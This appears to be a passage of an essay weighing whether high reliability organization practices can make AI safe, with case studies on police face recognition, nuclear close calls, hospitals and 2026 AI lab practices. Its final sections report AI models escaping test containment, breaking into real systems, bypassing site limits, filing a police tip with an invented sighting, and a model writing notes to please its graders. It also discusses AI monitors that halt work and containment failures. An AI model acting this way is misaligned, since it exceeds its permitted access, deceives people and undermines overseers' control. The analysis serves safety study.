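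The difference matters for his own example, South Wales Police's use of live face recognition. Cameras at public events compared passing faces with a watchlist and alerted officers to possible matches. Over 15 deployments, the system produced 234 correct alerts and 2,451 false ones, so 91.3 percent of the alerts were false. Dietterich explained that police who want to catch every wanted person must accept weak matches, which produces many false alarms.

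The 91.3 percent is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of passers-by who were wrongly flagged. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) estimates that the force scanned about 500,000 faces in some 50 deployments. The 2,451 false alerts equal about one in 200 of those faces, but they came from only 15 of the deployments, so the rate there must have been higher.

The gap between the two measures can be very large. In a five-month trial in Western Australia, nine of 292 alerts were wrong. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) reports this as 3.08 percent of alerts but 0.00065 percent of faces. The share of faces matters to a passer-by wondering how likely the system is to flag them by mistake, while an officer who has just received an alert needs the share of alerts.

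Dietterich thought the Welsh force could probably handle its false alarms. Staff at an event have time to compare the two pictures, look for patterns in the errors and check the watchlist. In the AIhub version he also included backup methods for cases where the software is known to be weak, such as recognizing people with dark skin. An officer whose body camera recognizes faces has no time for these checks when facing someone believed to be armed. Dietterich could not imagine any organizational design that would let an officer in a firefight handle a false alert properly.

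### What happened in South Wales

Early figures from South Wales support his view that staff can filter out false alerts, though officers acted on a larger share of these alerts as they became rarer. According to *Has using facial recognition to combat crime in south Wales* (Peskett, 2025), the first deployment, at the 2017 Champions League final, produced about 2,500 wrong alerts, and officers intervened on only five of them. (The published totals for the event do not quite add up.) The event therefore probably accounts for most of the false alarms in Dietterich's example. Officers acted on 21 of 88 wrong alerts in 2018 (24 percent) and 21 of 59 in 2019 (36 percent). The remaining errors may have been more convincing or, more worryingly, officers may have come to trust the system more. The figures cannot show which explanation is right.

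Peskett's article also corrects Dietterich's claim that the police had "caught" 234 people with outstanding warrants. The force had made only 93 arrests through face recognition by 2025. Its watchlists also included vulnerable people and people of interest to intelligence officers, so a correct alert did not always call for an arrest.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against the force on three grounds. Officers had too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court still considered its use of the technology proportionate and saw no clear evidence that the software was biased. Dietterich could easily imagine such a force as highly reliable, and it would have met the mildest version of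 his rule. But the ruling shows that it had neglected some of the checks he had in mind, so it would have failed the strictest version.

Since then its record has improved. Nation.Cymru's *Live facial recognition deployments see shoplifters and offenders wanted on warrant identified* (2025) reports six years and more than 80 deployments without a false alert, and no wrongful arrest at any time. The UK's data protection regulator found clear rules and lawfully obtained watchlist images, according to Swansea Bay News' *Watchdog gives high marks to South Wales Police over facial recognition use*. A high reliability organization would still ask how many wanted people the cameras missed, which these figures do not include. A stricter matching threshold reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people pass undetected.

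The force has also given officers a face recognition app for their phones, which is closer to the body camera that worried Dietterich. Swansea Bay News' *South Wales and Gwent police roll out facial recognition app* reports that the inspector in charge praised the app's value in "fast-moving situations". Officers choose whom to scan, so human judgment can introduce errors before the software runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarizes the *Guardian*'s report, ethnic minority people made up 24 percent of the people officers selected in 2025, compared with 7 percent of the population and 11 percent of arrests. The article adds that the force is reviewing its approach.

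Face recognition has come more slowly to body cameras. Axon, a leading American manufacturer, decided against it in 2019 on the advice of its ethics board. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon cameras. Officers on the street received no alerts, and staff reviewed the matches later, so the design avoids the situation Dietterich feared.

Time to check is not enough on its own. In November 2026, British police inspectors reported that some investigators searching recorded images with facial recognition did not know that a match was only a lead and required further inquiries (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as sufficient grounds (McConvey, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use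 facial recognition*, 2026). These investigators had the time that Dietterich's argument requires but did not use it properly.

### Should an AI system be able to stop its own team?

Dietterich's most unusual proposal is that the AI should watch the team and be able to halt its work. The threats he lists in the note include complacency, overconfidence, reduced attention, hubris and self-importance. In the AIhub version, he argues that the AI should be able to call a halt because any human member of a high reliability organization can.

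The comparison is weaker than it looks. When a sailor stops flights because of a lost tool, others can verify the report by searching the deck, but they can't check for hubris that way. The Colgan investigators had the cockpit recording, the flight data and a year to study them, but still could not determine why the captain missed the falling speed or how much fatigue had contributed to the pilots' errors.

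A machine could have detected some of the behavior in the recordings. The pilots held a personal conversation below 10,000 feet, where the rules forbid it, and did not react as the speed dropped. On the *McCain*, software could have compared the order to slow down with the setting of the two throttles. A monitor could look for such missed responses without having to diagnose complacency. Dietterich comes closer to this approach in his Canberra slides, where he wants the AI to detect communication failures and misunderstandings.

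False alarms would be a serious problem even with a good detector. Suppose a team is dangerously complacent in 10 of 10,000 shifts. A monitor that catches nine of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,990 will cause about 100 false halts. About 92 percent of its halts will be false, almost the same proportion as in the South Wales example. Each false halt interrupts the work, and a team that has been through ten of them will be inclined to ignore the next halt.

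Halting can be dangerous. A surgeon cannot leave a patient halfway through an operation, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. When the Colgan autopilot disconnected, it left two startled pilots with an aircraft close to a stall. Holding fire would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the missile had been real. Dietterich handles this better in his Canberra version than in the note, because there he has the AI switch to a safe backup plan if teamwork breaks down. Someone has to prepare such a plan for every stage of the work.

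European law permits the more promising kind of monitoring. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its definition of emotion recognition covers emotions and intentions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and its preamble excludes physical states such as fatigue in pilots and drivers. Software that compares a throttle setting with an order uses no biometric data, so the ban does not apply to it. Software meant to detect overconfidence in a surgeon's voice would probably have to rely on the safety exception. The Act does not cover purely military systems.

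By 2026, developers were putting more emphasis on people's power to stop machines. THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (September 2026) reported that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above an AI model's autonomy and the completion of its task, and requires the model to accept shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

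The people and the AI can each have the power to stop the work without conflict, because neither needs the other's agreement to call a halt. They conflict when the team wants to restart or to switch off the monitor. Under a code like Microsoft's, the people must have the final say in both cases, which also fits Dietterich's view that the human leader bears the moral responsibility.

The drawback is that an overconfident team can overrule a warning about its own overconfidence. On Flight 3407, an automatic device called a stick pusher correctly pushed the nose down three times to end the stall, and the captain made matters worse by pulling against it. When there is time, an organization could require someone outside the team to approve a restart. Pilots in a cockpit don't have that time, so they have to learn beforehand what the machine will do and why. The NTSB found that pilots needed more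 of this training with the stick pusher.

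## Does the evidence support the case, and does it extend to AI developers?

Dietterich's argument depends on the five practices causing low accident rates, and the Berkeley studies could not show that they do. The researchers picked organizations with a reputation for safety and described how they worked, but did not compare them with similar organizations that had suffered disasters. Nobody can tell from the studies whether a refinery that had a disaster also examined its near misses and let its experts decide in a crisis. Defenders reply, fairly, that the group was exploring and had to find out what safe organizations do before others could test whether those practices prevent accidents.

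A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when the accident in question is very rare. An organization with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year has a 74 percent chance of getting through thirty years without one. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, that figure rises to 97 percent.

### Close calls with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for signs of luck in the history of the US nuclear weapons command. This case should have favored the Berkeley group, because the command had strict discipline, plenty of money and no accidental nuclear war on its record. Sagan found a long series of close calls.

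One false alarm came in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots who thought war had begun headed for the runway in nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove out to stop them.

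Sagan also argued that safeguards can create dangers of their own. In 1968, a B-52 carrying nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, where it had been monitoring an early-warning radar so that commanders would know if an attack had destroyed it. If the bomber had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack. Dietterich's proposals also add safeguards, including an AI monitor with the power to halt work, and by Sagan's argument these could create new dangers too.

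Todd La Porte of the Berkeley group answered in "A Strawman Speaks Up" (1994) that his colleagues had never claimed that good organization could prevent every accident. The dispute is hard to settle because both sides can cite the same event as evidence. The interceptors at Volk Field show how close the system came to disaster, and the officer's drive shows that someone on the spot could stop it. La Porte's modest claim is enough for Dietterich's premise that some organizations have very few serious accidents, but not for the rule that nobody should deploy AI where they cannot prevent catastrophic errors, because even very few accidents may be too many when one would be a catastrophe.

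### Is a reliable organization a safe one?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her co-authors Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and John Carroll criticized both Perrow and the Berkeley group in "Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations" (2009). They argued that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, while a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable loss.

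The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 illustrates the difference between reliability and safety. The most likely explanation is that the legs jolted their sensors as they unfolded, the software registered the signal as a touchdown, and the engines shut off while the craft was still well above the ground. In that case, each part worked as designed. Conversely, a machine that shuts down at the slightest fault is unreliable but may be very safe.

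This criticism of the Berkeley group is partly about the meaning of a word, since the group used "reliability" to mean avoiding disasters. Two other criticisms are more substantial. One is that letting people on the spot decide can be dangerous, because they may not see how their decision affects the rest of the system. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had this problem, while other units could see more of the airspace.

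The other is that the organizations in the original studies had unusually stable technology. The forum post *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* describes aircraft carriers as crewed mostly by 20-year-olds with little training. The crew changed constantly, but they were learning jobs that others had worked out over many years. AI companies replace their models every few months. Fire crews meet a different fire each time, which suggests that the practices can cope with some novelty, but the physics of fire stays the same.

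### What happened when hospitals adopted the practices

Hospitals offer the nearest thing to a test, because many of them adopted the practices deliberately and counted injuries before and after.

Stephen Muething and colleagues published one of the best-known results, from Cincinnati Children's Hospital, in *Pediatrics* in 2012. The hospital trained staff in error prevention, improved its analysis of what caused safety events and changed its governance. Serious safety events fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 adjusted patient-days. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* describes a report from another hospital group, where such events fell to zero over nine years. In that report, an event was serious if a departure from the standard of care reached a patient and did more than minor temporary harm.

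The effects are large, but the study designs are weak. A hospital that compares itself with its own past cannot separate the program's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in those years. The counts also depend on what staff report and how managers classify it, so a drop in recorded events could mean fewer injuries or just fewer reports. In the hospital group that reached zero, doctors had no formal training in reporting and usually told a nurse, who filed the report for them.

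Stephanie Veazie, Kim Peterson and colleagues reviewed this literature in "Implementing High-Reliability Organization Principles Into Practice" (2022). They found that programs with several components that ran for at least two years were associated with better safety culture and fewer serious safety events. They rated the strength of the evidence as low because only one study, of fair quality, had evaluated each program. Hospitals introduced the components together, so the results do not show which of them mattered.

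The practices probably help, then. But hospitals harm patients one at a time, and often enough for researchers to count the cases, so even a perfect trial there would provide little evidence about the rare catastrophe that worries Dietterich.

### Dietterich's later position

By 2024, Dietterich no longer relied on the five practices alone. In his slides from that year, he presented them alongside ideas from Leveson and from David Woods, who researches resilience engineering, the study of how systems adapt to surprise.

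Leveson treats safety as a control problem, like keeping a room at a steady temperature. A thermostat needs a goal, a way to act, a model of how the room responds and a reading of the current temperature. If the reading is wrong, the thermostat will do the wrong thing even though nothing in it has broken. Leveson argues that many accidents happen this way, at every level from the machine to the government.

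In Dietterich's 2025 slides, the "controller" of an automated car consists of an AI controller, a driver, a safety monitor, a team that updates the system, the companies that build and maintain the car, government regulators, and the officials who make the laws. Systems drift toward the edge of safety unless they all counteract disturbances, from new kinds of hazard to staff reductions. Dietterich notes that only humans do this work today, and asks whether AI could help.

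Dietterich combines Woods's idea of being "poised to adapt" with a theory of why engineered systems are "robust yet fragile". Designers who optimize for cost, weight and power produce a design that withstands every hazard they listed but is so close to the limits of what is workable that a small change in conditions can break it. Since designers cannot list every hazard, Dietterich wants them to treat a finished design as one path through a space of possible designs, and to keep the tools and records for exploring that space "on standby" so that they can take another path when a new hazard appears.

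This answers two of the objections. A team that expects to keep redesigning does not need the stable technology that the Berkeley organizations had. Including developers and regulators also corrects the note's narrow focus on the organization that uses the AI, the weakness that Ding's account of the *Vincennes* exposed.

The evidence for Dietterich's case is incomplete. He offers no accident figures for organizations that combine the three approaches. He also does not address Leveson's objection to local decisions, although the 2024 slides recommend both her hierarchy of controllers and letting authority pass to whoever can solve the problem. The counts of anomalies and near misses that he takes from the 1999 paper as indicators are hard to interpret, because a rising count may mean that the system is getting more dangerous or that people have become better at noticing trouble.

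### Why general-purpose AI is harder

Dietterich wrote the original note mainly for organizations that deploy AI, such as police forces and navies. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, which was based on about ten hours of reading, tentatively concluded that companies that develop AI could also use some of the same practices, such as tracking failures and auditing their own habits.

It raised two doubts. The first is that a mistake on a carrier deck usually causes an accident quickly, while a mistake in AI research may not show for a long time. The design of new aircraft, or dangerous biological research, might therefore be a better model than flight operations. The second is that deference to expertise is awkward when the people who know most about building AI are not the ones who think most carefully about how it could go wrong.

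Dietterich gave his own reasons for caution in the 2025 slides. Traditional safety engineering starts by defining the conditions in which a system will operate. For a self-driving truck on a freeway, engineers can divide them into scenarios, list the hazards in each and set a target such as one death per 100 million hours. A general-purpose model has no defined operating conditions, unless someone builds a narrow application on top of it, and it could cause a very wide range of harms. New technology keeps changing both the conditions and the harms. Dietterich also thinks the "controller" is poorly developed, from the organizations that manage these systems after release to the regulators, and lists competition between nations as part of the problem.

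*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* develops the first of these reasons further. It was written by a safety researcher who used to work alongside engineers building parts for submarine-launched missiles and a solar probe. Those engineers began by knowing exactly what a part had to do in every situation that mattered. They built models to predict its behavior and compared them with large numbers of measurements from tests. Studying near misses supported this work but could not replace it. If a company asks an AI system to found and run an innovative business, however, nobody can specify what the system should do on a given day, and the system is valuable because it can work without those instructions.

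A commenter on the post replied by pointing to Leveson's methods, which start from the losses people want to prevent. Engineers identify the system states that could lead to those losses, then look for ways the controls could allow those states. They don't need to specify everything else. For example, they can define and guard against the state "a model under test can reach the open internet" without knowing how the model will solve its test.

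The post anticipates this kind of reply and rejects it for highly capable systems. Such a system will find loopholes in a list of prohibitions, and nobody knows how to build one that reliably obeys a general rule like "don't do bad things". The post also distinguishes reliability from robustness, since a car may work 99.99 percent of the time on a warm, dry track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Yet its conclusion is close to Dietterich's. It argues that the engineers' methods are the bare minimum for a technology that must work the first time, and that AI companies have neither the culture nor the time to use them.

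Another commenter hoped to build a reliable system from unreliable AI systems, as engineers do with computer hardware. If three independent reviewers each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions, only 0.1 percent will get past all three. But three copies of one model may all miss the same actions, like similar image classifiers in an ensemble, so 10 percent would still get through.

In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer describes a problem that the Berkeley organizations did not have. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI; the piece gives only its author's views.) Engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tire, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. A company that trains a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive without being caught. That would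 turn an evident failure into a hidden one, and preoccupation with failure works only if people can detect the failures.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

By 2026 the distinction between AI developers and the organizations that deploy AI had become less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI were using their own models as agents internally and testing them in ways that could affect other people's computers, so Dietterich's note applied to them even before they released a model.

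In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown vulnerability, in an incident that involved the AI company Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests, and it found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access.

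Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search had missed some records, and that in August the company found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. The scan found the same four cases again, and no others as serious.

This search is an example of preoccupation with failure on a scale no human team could manage, and it partly answers Dietterich's question about whether AI can help. But the January case went unnoticed for seven months, and the search began only because another company had reported a failure.

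Anthropic later disclosed less serious cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, reports that Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In one instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a tip about a homicide, leaving the name and contact fields blank. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, as quoted in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

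Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal, and it notified the agencies involved. Publishing them fits the practice of reporting small errors. But Anthropic found the January break-in far too late to stop the test that led to it, whereas the sailor who lost a tool on the carrier reported it in time to ground the aircraft.

Anthropic most lacked sensitivity to operations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterward, and its monitoring was weakest for tests run by outside partners. Its reluctance to simplify was also uneven, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

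The same document contains Anthropic's best examples of the practices. In February, a model in training began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders instead of doing the work, and discarded three days of training. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 percent of them. Both times it acted on weak signals, before the July disclosures. After the disclosures, it paused some tests and added software that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, it cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

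OpenAI's record is strongest on stopping work. In August, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Under the new procedures described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring software alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which helps protect against overconfidence.

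OpenAI stopped again from September 20 to October 1, this time suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If the August procedures still apply, nearly all the delay now comes from noticing a problem and deciding to halt, which can take up to an hour, long enough for an AI agent to do a great deal.

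OpenAI's September pause can be read as what a high reliability organization should do, because the company stopped its most important work over a limited breach. But the breach was also a second failure of containment, two months after the first. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

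During the pause, OpenAI moved toward the strictest version of Dietterich's deployment rule and applied it earlier, to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, the structured, evidence-based argument that other hazardous industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

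The pace of the work made all of this harder. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, the kind of drift toward the edge of safety that Leveson describes. Both companies slowed down on their own. Anthropic also wants the whole industry to adopt a verifiable way of slowing down together. That would need government, the part of the controller that Dietterich had found poorly developed a year earlier.
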